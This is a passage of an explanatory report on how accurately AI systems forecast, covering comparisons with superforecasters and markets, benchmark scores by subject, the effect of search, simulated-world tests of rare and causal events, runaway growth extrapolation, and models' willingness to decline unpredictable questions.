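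Good Judgment disputes the comparison, though it has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the Institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. The Institute itself accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December.

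Some people on the other side also have commercial ties. De Neufville has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville describes starting as a sceptic and coming to think that AI systems are close to top human performance.

### A comparison with people in 2026

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has tested AI systems, or bots, against people in its FutureEval tournaments. Ten professional forecasters answer some of the same new questions as the bots, which cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten bots that did best on the questions only bots answered. Choosing the bots by their results on those other questions keeps the comparison from favouring bots that were merely lucky.

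The table shows the bots' average score against the professionals, as reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
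| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap was far too small to be statistically significant. The spring tournament compared the teams on 99 questions, and its result was consistent with anything from a human lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. The 2026 results don't support Good Judgment's July claim that the professionals had won every Metaculus competition "by a large margin".

Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The professionals also had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, their margin was often larger.

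These bots are specialised forecasting systems. The spring's winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and web searches in parallel and combines repeated forecasts. The top bot scored −4.5 against the professionals that season, worse than the team of ten. Adding weaker bots to the team didn't help, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised ones, so a chatbot's forecast may be less accurate than the best results on these leaderboards.

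### How much comes from market prices?

ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price with each market question. An AI system can score well by copying that price, which makes it hard to tell how much its forecasting adds. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cites the Forecasting Research Institute's own finding that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

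ForecastBench reports results on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

ForecastBench adjusts the Brier score for the difficulty of the questions, then converts it to a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used ForecastBench's data and scoring code to work out how useful the market prices are for forecasting. Its results cover market questions in August 2026.

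| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the supplied price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than forecasting 50% every time when they weren't given the market price. They improved greatly when they had it, but copying it unchanged would have worked even better. About half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so copying gave a good answer to many questions that were already nearly settled.

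The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning, so the AI's access to them does not make the comparison unfair. But because both had the prices, their equal performance on these questions is weaker evidence that either could forecast well without them.

Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts, including the superforecasters', with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 sets were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. This was a demanding comparison because that price was ten days newer than the supplied one. But even by the easier standard, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying the supplied price.

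Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could beat the newer price. Each beat it by a margin that would be statistically significant in a single test, but not after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that this correction is too strict for these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is reasonable, and it leaves moderate evidence that both sets of forecasts contain information that the market price doesn't reflect.

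Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one success is weak evidence of better judgement. Raising a correct forecast from 92% to 100% improves its Brier score by only 0.0064, whereas the same change would have worsened the score by 0.15 if there had been no cut.

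### Scores on nine subjects

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) compares subjects using a new benchmark, FABENCH, which contains 287 yes-or-no questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. One question is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for April to June would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The events were two days to six months away, with a median of 62 days.

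The researchers already knew the outcomes, so they had to keep them from the models. The models could search about 20 million news pages saved before 1 July, and live web pages that another AI model had checked for later information. The researchers also blocked prediction-market sites, so FABENCH tests independent forecasting better than questions that include a market price.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest with both sources, at 58.4 on the Brier Index, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5. An index of 58.4 is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.173, which is about 31% less error than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Although the two models had nearly the same overall accuracy, GPT-6 Astra's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for Claude Opus 5.5.

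The eight models that could search scored an average of 63.2 on health, 49.8 on weather and 49.1 on culture. These scores don't necessarily mean that health is predictable and weather is not.

The table shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. The third column gives the share of each subject's questions whose answer was yes. The fourth gives the score someone would have got by using that share as their probability for every question in the subject.

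| Subject | Questions | Answer was yes | Index for always stating that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 77 | 62% | 51.5 |
| Economy | 65 | 49% | 50.0 |
| Politics | 33 | 73% | 55.5 |
| Technology | 27 | 78% | 58.4 |
| Health | 24 | 62% | 51.6 |
| Sports | 17 | 53% | 50.1 |
| Culture | 16 | 69% | 53.7 |
| Geopolitics | 15 | 60% | 51.0 |
| Weather | 13 | 69% | 53.8 |

The answer was yes for 78% of the technology questions. Someone who gave 78% to every one of them would have scored 58.4 on technology, as high as GPT-6 Astra's score on the whole benchmark. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but the example shows that 58 can be an excellent score on one subject and an unimpressive one on another. Over all 287 questions, the answer was yes 62% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's skill falls from 31% to about 27% when measured against a forecaster who always said 62%.

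The same effect can make a model seem to have got better or worse. Wang and colleagues also built a set of 300 Polymarket questions from March, only 22% of which turned out yes. Without search, the model GLM 5.3 scored 60.4 on that set and 53.2 on the July questions. But its skill over the base rate was about 9% on the March set and 7% on the July set, so most of the seven-point difference in score came from the questions.

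### Why these scores do not rank subjects by predictability

Some subjects have very few questions. Weather has only 13, so a single outcome can move its score by three points. If a model gives one of those questions a 70% chance and the event happens, its squared error is 0.09. If the event had not happened, the error would have been 0.49, and a weather score of 49.8 would have fallen to about 46.8. Several studies from 2025 also broke results down by subject, including studies by Karkar and Chopra and by Lu, and KalshiBench, which used questions from Kalshi. They too had few questions on each subject, and they tested models that newer ones have since replaced.

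The choice of threshold matters at least as much. FABENCH's questions often ask whether a figure will be above or below a recent or typical value: the last published statistic, the share price on 30 June, the figure for the same month of the previous year, or a previous film's opening weekend. This sensibly avoids questions with obvious answers, but it leaves many questions with close to even odds.

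Suppose an economist expects growth of 0.5% next quarter, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a typical size of 0.3 points. The chance that growth will exceed 0.6% is then about 37%, and the chance that it will exceed zero is about 95%. Over many such questions, the economist could expect a Brier Index of about 52 with the first threshold and 79 with the second, despite knowing the same amount about the economy in both cases.

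The score also depends on how far ahead the forecaster is predicting and what tools it has. Many of FABENCH's questions concern events more than a month away, when a weather service can offer little more than the seasonal base rate for any particular day. A poor score on those questions doesn't show how well the forecaster would predict tomorrow's rain. At shorter horizons, a language model may do badly just because it didn't find a forecast from a proper weather model. Good Judgment similarly notes that nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorologists have models for that.

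*Prediction Arena* (2026) tested six AI models as traders on Kalshi, where many weather questions concern the temperature or rainfall on a single day. Weather made up 71% to 97% of each model's completed bets, so the overall results are weak evidence of skill on other subjects. On politics, the models generally won fewer than half of their bets, which the study links to the difficulty of political forecasting. But someone who pays 20 cents for a contract worth $1 if it wins needs to win only one time in five to break even, so a low share of winning bets can come from betting on long shots rather than from poor forecasting.

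Subject labels can be arbitrary. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) assigns a question that fits several subjects to whichever one its program processes first, usually in alphabetical order. A question about a climate law could therefore count as climate instead of politics just because "climate" comes first alphabetically.

A good score on a subject is evidence that a forecaster can answer questions like those in the test, equally far ahead and with the same tools. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI forecaster on a health question should therefore check which health questions it was tested on. For example, a record of predicting whether regulators will approve drugs on schedule would be little evidence that it can predict the start of the next pandemic.

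### When searching the news helps

Access to both news and web pages improved all eight models, by 3.4 points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, at 55.0. With search, it read less than one full page per question and gained only 2.4 points. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights, scored 51.4 without search, then read nearly seven pages per question and gained 5.8 points. Models that read more tended to gain more, but there were only eight and they differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the reading caused the gains.

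Some of the improvement could have come from web pages that accidentally revealed the outcome, but probably not much. The news archive contained nothing saved after the forecast date, and using it alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement.

Search helped most where the decisive information was already public. One question asked whether South Korea's central bank would keep its interest rate at 2.5% in July. Without search, the models relied on the bank's long run of decisions not to change the rate and put the chance at 60 to 83%. News reports showed that the bank's committee had split over its last decision and that inflation was speeding up. With search, every model lowered its estimate to 30% or less. The bank did raise the rate.

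With both sources, scores rose by an average of 6.3 points on technology, 5.4 on culture and 4.0 on health, but fell by 0.7 on geopolitics. Questions on the first three subjects often ask whether an announced event, such as a film opening or a drug approval, will happen on time, and the best evidence may be on a company's or regulator's own website. Wang and colleagues suggest that news coverage of conflicts and negotiations is largely commentary and competing predictions, which may not help much. The fall could also be chance, since there were only 15 geopolitics questions.

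In one case, search led models to rely on a weak source over a better one. The question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. Using only the news archive, every model put the chance at 40% or less. With web search instead, four of the eight raised it to between 50 and 75%. At least two of those four gave more weight to a possible launch window circulating on social media than to a newer statement from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. There was no launch by the deadline. The models may have given the social media report more weight because it was more specific than the official statement.

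Search doesn't help AI forecasters much when the experts they find are wrong. Models gave a 72 to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend, because industry forecasts were well above that. The film earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Some models found more pessimistic forecasts but treated them as unlikely extremes. Asking several AI forecasters would not have revealed the mistake, since they all relied on the same public consensus.

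Models also sometimes applied accurate information to the wrong case. One question was whether the US Mint would release a coin showing Donald Trump by mid-September. The models found that a planned gold coin would take months to produce and applied that timeline to every Trump coin. They did not account for a $1 coin that the Mint released on a faster, unannounced schedule.

Wang and colleagues averaged the models' Brier scores on each question, with and without search, and compared the average with 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast. Search moved 41 questions from worse than 0.25 to better, and 11 the other way. Seven of those 11 were about finance. Another 76 questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, stayed worse than 0.25 with or without search.

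That quarter may include reasonable forecasts, because any forecast on the wrong side of 50% scores worse than 0.25. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance to every event would be on the wrong side 30% of the time. Overconfidence is the bigger problem, because a wrong forecast of 99%, like the highest one for *Moana*, has a squared error of 0.98, compared with 0.49 for a wrong forecast of 70%.

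Search may also not help on every set of questions. On 232 questions with a forecast date in March, the news archive lowered the scores of two of the three models tested. Those models could make only 20 searches or page reads per question, compared with 100 in the July test. An earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite found that a single round of search with a weak search engine barely helped, but letting the model plan further searches as it went helped considerably.

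### Comparison with markets when prices are hidden

FABENCH also compares the models with market prices, which the models could not look up on the markets' own sites. For 54 of the questions, Wang and colleagues found a matching contract on Polymarket and recorded its price about a minute before the forecast date. Without search, every model scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market. With both sources, six of the eight came within 3 points of the market, and the best three scored slightly above it.

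This suggests that AI forecasters can reach roughly the market's accuracy from public information, without copying its prices. But 54 questions are too few to establish a small lead, and some of the markets were easy to match. Of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket, half came from markets with about $10,000 or less in total trades. With so little trading, a price may not reflect public information that a diligent researcher could find, so matching it is less impressive than matching the price in a large election market.

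## Why do AI forecasters struggle with rare events, broken trends and what-if questions?

Most of the evidence that AI forecasters match the best humans comes from questions about the next few weeks or months, each with one real outcome. Such questions tell us little about how well a model forecasts rare events. If it gives events a 5% chance when the true chance is 1%, it takes a hundred or more similar cases to notice the error. Questions with one real outcome are also a poor test of what-if forecasts, because nobody can observe the alternative, such as how the economy would have done if the other side had won an election.

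### Replaying a simulated world

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by asking 24 language models about simulated worlds. The worlds came from a city-building game (Micropolis, a free release of the 1989 SimCity), a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete (FreeCiv), and a program that simulates how a disease spreads (Starsim). The test has three steps.

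1. Run the simulated world to a chosen moment and save it.
2. Give the models a written report of its state and history, and ask them what will happen next.
3. Replay the world from the saved moment 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a flood happens in 30 of the replays, its true probability is about 3%.

If we know an event's true probability, we can separate a forecaster's error from bad luck. Lee and colleagues leave out the part of the expected Brier score that comes from unavoidable chance. The rest, the excess score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, so a perfect forecast scores zero. If a model gives 10% to an event with a true probability of 30%, its excess score is 0.04. On a single real event, the same forecast would have a Brier score of 0.81 if the event happened and 0.01 if it didn't.

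The excess Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about very rare events. A forecast of 5% for an event with a true probability of 0.1% is 50 times too high, but its excess score is only 0.0024. The researchers therefore scored forecasts of rare events with a logarithmic score, which is more sensitive to such errors.

A perfect score may have been out of reach because the models saw only the report, while the replays started from the complete saved world. The models were also at a disadvantage because the researchers ran them at low reasoning settings wherever they could control this. When the researchers raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 strategy-game questions, five improved, but only slightly. The test included Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol but not the newest models of late 2026.

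### Rare events in a simulated city

The city game runs without a mayor, and disasters such as floods, earthquakes and plane crashes occasionally strike. Lee and colleagues asked 24 models about events three to ten game years ahead. In 940 of the questions, the event had a true probability of 5% or less, with an average of 1.5%. Every model's average forecast for these events was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%, though more capable models overestimated less.

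Part of this gap would appear even if the models had used the report as well as possible. If two cities have identical reports, but a flood has a 1% chance in one and a 9% chance in the other, the best forecast for both is 5%. If a researcher then examines only events with a true probability of 5% or less, the second city is excluded and the forecast for the first looks five times too high.

A base rate has the same disadvantage, so it is a fairer comparison. For each question, Lee and colleagues averaged the true probabilities of the same event in the other 14 cities. On rare events, 16 of the 24 models beat this base rate. Most models therefore extracted useful information from the report, even though their probabilities were too high.

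Forecasts also depend on how many questions a prompt contains. In a smaller test with eight models, forecasts for rare events were about 15 percentage points too high when each prompt contained one question, 10 points with four questions and 7 points with 50. The difference arose partly because some models copied "0.65", which the instructions gave as an example of the answer format. GPT-5 Mini gave exactly that answer to almost a quarter of the questions asked alone. Removing those answers reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. People who ask a chatbot about one possible disaster at a time may therefore get the most exaggerated forecasts.

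### When the base rate wins

In the strategy game, the models had more trouble with ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues saved eight games at turn 60 and asked what would happen over the next 30 to 150 turns. The table shows excess Brier scores on 750 questions whose true probabilities were spread evenly between 5% and 95%.

| Forecaster | Excess score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Base rate from the other seven games | 0.074 |
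| Always 50% | 0.075 |
| Best model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.103 |
| Average of the 24 models | 0.141 |

The even spread of probabilities gives an advantage to a forecaster who always says 50%, but the base rate shows that better forecasts were possible. The models' forecasts averaged 31%, while the true probabilities averaged 50%. The models also had trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base rate.

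The base rate came from the results of other games, so it had information the models lacked. By turn 60, civilisations had hardly begun to capture cities or build wonders, and most grew strongly afterwards. A model that relied on the first 60 turns would expect too little change. The models did better when asked which of two civilisations would be ahead. Their forecasts were then neither too high nor too low on average, and the correlation rose to 0.48.

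Some models scored well on rare events because they tended to give low probabilities. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first of the 24 models on the game's rare events but 22nd on the 750 ordinary questions. On 50 nearly certain events, with an average true probability of 98%, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. A low forecast for a rare event is therefore weak evidence that the model identified it as rare.

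### "What if X happens?" and "what would X cause?"

People often ask about the future to help them make a choice, so they need to know what difference the choice would make. Alexander distinguishes conditional questions from causal ones, which are easy to confuse. "How likely is a bad economy if the Democrats win the election?" is a conditional question, while "Would a Democratic victory make the economy worse?" is a causal one. The answers can differ because a bad economy may already have helped the Democrats win.

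Suppose the economy is equally likely to be good or bad before the election. The opposition wins 75% of the time when it is bad and 25% when it is good. Whoever wins, a bad economy has a 70% chance of being bad the next year, and a good one has a 30% chance of turning bad. The chance of a bad economy after an opposition victory is then

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%.

Suppose the chance of an economic downturn is 60% after an opposition victory and 40% after a government victory, even though the winner has no effect on the economy. A forecaster who gives these two numbers has answered the conditional question correctly, but a voter who blames the opposition for the 20-point difference is wrong.

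Lee and colleagues tested conditional questions in the strategy game by asking for a forecast, revealing one later fact, such as that a civilisation had lost at least three cities, and asking again. To find the true probability given that fact, they counted outcomes only in the replays where it was true. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, with an average change of 17 points in the forecast and 7 in the true probability. Overall, the models' second forecasts were no more accurate than their first.

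The models' first forecasts were a bigger problem than their revisions. Someone who knew the true original probability but ignored the new fact would have had an excess score of 0.015, while the best model scored 0.089.

The disease simulation tested the models on causal questions by having them forecast new infections after a vaccination campaign on day 21, in simulated regions of 5,000 people each. Replays with and without vaccination started from the same saved epidemic, so any consistent difference between them was an effect of the vaccine. In the slowest-spreading epidemic, the median number of new infections between days 20 and 40 was 1,669 without a vaccine, 863 with 25% of people vaccinated, 388 with 50% and 55 with 90%.

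The models handled this better than the strategy game. Of the 23 that answered every question, 22 scored better than if they had repeated their own no-vaccine forecasts, and more capable models were generally more accurate. But the scores measure how well the models predicted the number of infections, not how well they estimated the vaccine's effect. Even when forecasting without vaccination, only seven of 24 models beat a simple calculation using standard epidemic equations and numbers supplied in the report.

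The effects of real policies can rarely be calculated from equations. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on real conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

A forecaster could approach causal questions by making many conditional forecasts that differ in only one respect. In the election example, the forecaster would compare the two winners separately for a good and a bad starting economy, and would find no difference. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person but manageable for an AI system. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out a condition that affects both the election and the economy. Alexander knows of at least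 one company that tries something like this, but knows of no study of how well it works.

### Growth that suddenly stops

More capable models usually forecast better, but *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports an exception for quantities that grow faster and faster and then stop growing. The researchers asked up to 30 models for a range, given as five percentiles, instead of a single probability. The outcome should stay below the 90th percentile 90% of the time.

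In the main experiment, the models saw the first 60 days of 50 simulated epidemics as plain numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission. The control series grew in a straight line before a sudden drop. The researchers ranked the models by general capability and by the accuracy of their forecast ranges. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models gave more accurate ranges.

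| Series | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |

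The control shows that a sudden drop alone does not cause the problem. More capable models seem to detect accelerating growth sooner and extend it further, so the top of their forecast range can end up far above the outcome when growth stops. Influenza forecasts probably avoided the problem because extending flu's growth produces smaller errors. Even in the fastest-growing historical flu epidemics, the typical overshoot was only threefold.

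Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because they already knew growth had stopped in each. Those results show that the failure can happen with real data, but not how often. The measles data are a better guide to its frequency, because they include every usable season in every state from 1928 to 1962.

Telling the models what the numbers represented did not reliably help. Given the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series, more capable models gave better ranges again, though they may have recalled the pandemic. Context made no difference for hyperinflation. Four models correctly described the crisis in 46 of 48 answers to direct questions, so missing historical knowledge was not the main problem. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts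 were about seven million times too high.

A comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 models suggests that both size and later training contribute to these errors. It covered a smaller and a larger model, each with and without the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For simulated epidemics 210 days ahead, this training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never increased the error that much for straight-line growth without a crash.

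The pattern may not hold for newer models or for other tests. In an earlier version of the strategy game, more capable models also gave worse ranges at the longest horizon, but in the November test they gave better ranges at every horizon. Lee and colleagues used newer models, different questions and 1,000 replays instead of a single outcome, and any of these changes could explain the reversal. The ranges were still poor, containing between 22% and 77% of outcomes, depending on the model, when they should have contained 90%.

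### How a yes-or-no score can hide the failure

The May study found that more capable models did better when the same forecasts were turned into yes-or-no predictions. To see how this can happen, suppose two models forecast next month's cases of a disease, and 1,200 people fall ill.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 1,000 cases | 60% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.04 |
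| 90th percentile | 2,000 cases | 50,000 cases |
| Penalty for the 90th percentile | 80 | 4,880 |

The penalty is one-tenth of the distance when the outcome falls below the 90th percentile, and nine-tenths when it falls above. Model B scores better on the yes-or-no question because it gave a higher probability to cases passing 1,000. Its range is much worse, and a hospital that prepared for 50,000 cases would waste a lot of money. A Brier score doesn't show this because it doesn't measure how far above 1,000 the model's range extended.

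Most of the benchmarks cited to show that AI forecasters match humans use yes-or-no questions, so their results are weak evidence of how well AI forecasters predict ranges for sales, prices or hospital admissions.

### Were the measles forecasts too high or too low?

The two studies used the same 1,339 seasons but seem to disagree about measles. In May, Merrill and colleagues wrote that more capable models set the top of their ranges too high, especially in routine seasons. In November, Lee and colleagues reported that models set the top too low. In forecasts 20 weeks ahead, 82% of outcomes were above the models' 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have been.

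A figure in the appendix to the May paper explains most of the disagreement. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes were below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have been. The ranges were usually too low in that study as well, though more capable models came somewhat closer to the correct share. But the May study ranked models by their average penalty, which depends on the size of the errors, while the November study counted how often outcomes exceeded the range.

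If a cautious model sets its 90th percentile 1,500 cases too low in each of ten seasons, its average penalty is 1,350. Suppose a bolder model sets its 90th percentile 500 cases too low in nine seasons and a million too high in the tenth. It does better in nine of the ten seasons, but its average penalty is about 10,400 because one extreme miss dominates the average, as with earthquake energy.

Some errors in the measles results are large enough to have this effect. Some of the better models had an average error of around 400 cases at 16 weeks, while at least three others, including o4-mini, had averages above 100,000. A forecast that is too low can't be off by more than the actual number of cases, so averages that large must come from forecasts that were far too high.

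The May explanation is partly that the models overshot in the routine seasons that make up most of the data. That still doesn't fit, because the 90th percentile was above the outcome in only about a fifth of cases. More likely, the models usually set the top of the range too low and occasionally set it far too high.

### Underestimating AI progress

With hyperinflation, the models predicted that growth would continue after it had ended. Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem by the end of the year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. That September, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

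One such miss proves little. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of a fault, but if they share a cause, they count for less than the same number of independent misses. Some experts deny that forecasters have a special problem with AI.

The base rate would have been even further off. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years after the prizes were announced, which is about 4% a year, or 2% for the half-year that remained. That rate came from a period when AI could not do research mathematics. The forecasters gave a higher probability, but it was still far too low. Someone who had concluded from the hyperinflation results that steep trends usually break would have given a lower probability than they did.

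## Do AI models recognise questions that nobody can answer in advance?

An AI forecaster that can't beat the base rate on a question could still help its user by making that clear. Researchers call this abstaining, which means the model either declines to give a forecast or gives only the base rate, with a note that it has nothing better. Models usually abstain when given only a question about something unpredictable, but some stop abstaining when the question comes with a page of data, even if the data are useless.

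### A missing fact or an unsettled outcome

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog needs 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and who asks how much to give. Nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight, which the owner can supply. The question "Will Bitcoin's price be higher in 30 days?" is clear and needs no further detail from the asker, but no search can find the answer until the 30 days have passed.

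Most tests of abstention use questions like the one about the dog. Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, most of which left out necessary information, assumed something false, depended on opinion or had out-of-date answers. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often made up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states can indicate that a problem has no solution even when the models go on to answer it.

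These results are weak evidence about forecasting. A model can detect a missing weight by checking what the calculation needs, but detecting that a price is unpredictable takes some knowledge of how prices behave and how far ahead anyone has managed to forecast them. *AbstentionBench* does include some questions about future events, and the models did well on them, with some scoring nearly perfectly on a set that mixed future events with unsolved problems. But the models were given only the question, whereas an AI forecaster with search tools decides whether to answer after reading pages of news and figures. A clear enough caveat also counted as abstaining.

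### Twelve models and a near coin toss

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 40 questions about whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later. The price rose in half the cases, and all the dates fell after the models' training data ended. Each prompt described a client who wanted advice and gave the model three choices: answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted every answer as a "commitment", whatever the probability.

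| What the model saw | Share of cases in which it answered |
|---|---|
| The question only | 6.5% |
| The question and two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel looked professional, with moving averages, trading volume and a label for the state of the market, but such figures are almost useless for predicting the direction of a price over ten days. To check that the models weren't responding to real information in the figures, Aggarwal ran another test on 24 market events. The models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel of real data and 37.6% of the time with a full one. Aggarwal then replaced every number on the full panel with a figure from another date, keeping the numbers consistent with one another so that no model could detect the change. The models answered 36.8% of the time, almost as often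 as with the real full panel.

The amount of data mattered much more than whether the data were true. In a smaller test on cryptocurrency prices, seven models never answered when the panel had no indicators, but answered 5% of the time with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

The models could read the panels accurately. When Aggarwal asked questions that could be answered from a panel, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6, no model declined to answer, and 99.9% of the answers were correct.

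Aggarwal repeated the main test on three other subjects. With the fullest panel, commitment rose to 35% for cryptocurrency prices, 37% for sports matches and 56% for rain ten days ahead. The rain result is the least convincing because its panel included the chance of rain from a weather ensemble, which has modest skill at ten days. A model that was given 24% and answered 24% may have been right to do so. Aggarwal also had no outcomes for the rain and sports questions, so couldn't check that they were unpredictable. Aggarwal, an independent researcher, ran all these experiments alone, but has published the models' outputs, which makes it easier for others to check them.

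### Asking first whether the question is knowable

When Aggarwal gave the models a short instruction to judge, before acting, whether a question was knowable, commitment with the full panel fell from 54% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%.

The models called 90% of the full-panel questions irreducible, meaning that no analysis could settle them. Across the bare and full-panel versions, they answered only 4 of the 910 questions they had labelled this way. Nearly all the answers they still gave were to the one question in ten that they had judged knowable, so once they had stated a judgement, they followed it closely.

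Aggarwal concludes that the models can already judge whether an outcome is knowable but fail to use that judgement when forecasting. The instruction may also have suggested the answer, since asking whether something is knowable hints that it may not be. In pilot runs, describing 50% as a coin flip in the prompt was enough to suppress the effect. Whichever explanation is right, a user can easily ask whether an outcome is knowable before requesting a forecast.

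### Large differences between models

The averages combine models that behaved in completely different ways. The table shows five of the twelve.

| Model | 24 market events, short panel | Same events, full panel | Crypto, sports and rain, fullest panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88–100% | 88–100% | 100% |
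| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |

Three Claude models account for most of the rise on the 24 market events. Three other models nearly always answered and four never did, although one of the four, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly produced output that Aggarwal's program couldn't read. Claude Haiku answered almost half of the full-panel questions in one test and none in the other, while Claude Opus went from answering 12.5% to answering 86.1%. Whether a model declines to answer one set of unpredictable questions is therefore a poor guide to whether it will decline the next.

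### Isn't 50% a good answer?

Aggarwal's definition counts an answer of "50%" about a coin toss as a commitment, even though that answer is correct. If only answers at least 15 percentage points away from 50% count, the commitment rate with the full panel falls from 54% to 7.5%. Most of the models' answers leaned only slightly in one direction. The average distance from 50% was 4.7 points without data and 7.7 points with the full panel.

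Leaning away from 50% still made the forecasts worse in this sample. Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.250, and the models scored 0.281. The price rose only 35% of the time when the models gave a rise a 55 to 65% chance, and 67% of the time when they gave it a 35 to 45% chance.

If the models were reliably wrong about price movements, a trader could make money by betting against them, so the movements would not be true coin tosses. A forecast of 58% on a coin toss worsens the expected score by only 0.08², or 0.0064, so most of the gap of 0.031 probably came from the models favouring the wrong direction in this particular period. The 257 answers covered at most 40 cases, and the models agreed with one another 90% of the time, usually by following recent price movements. If several prices happened to reverse, almost all the models would have been wrong together.

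The objection is therefore largely right about the headline figure. An answer of 50% is proper, and 54% greatly overstates how often the models gave a confident forecast. But the objection doesn't justify the models' leans away from 50%, which grew as the models were given more data, even though the data could not support them.

### Training a model to decline

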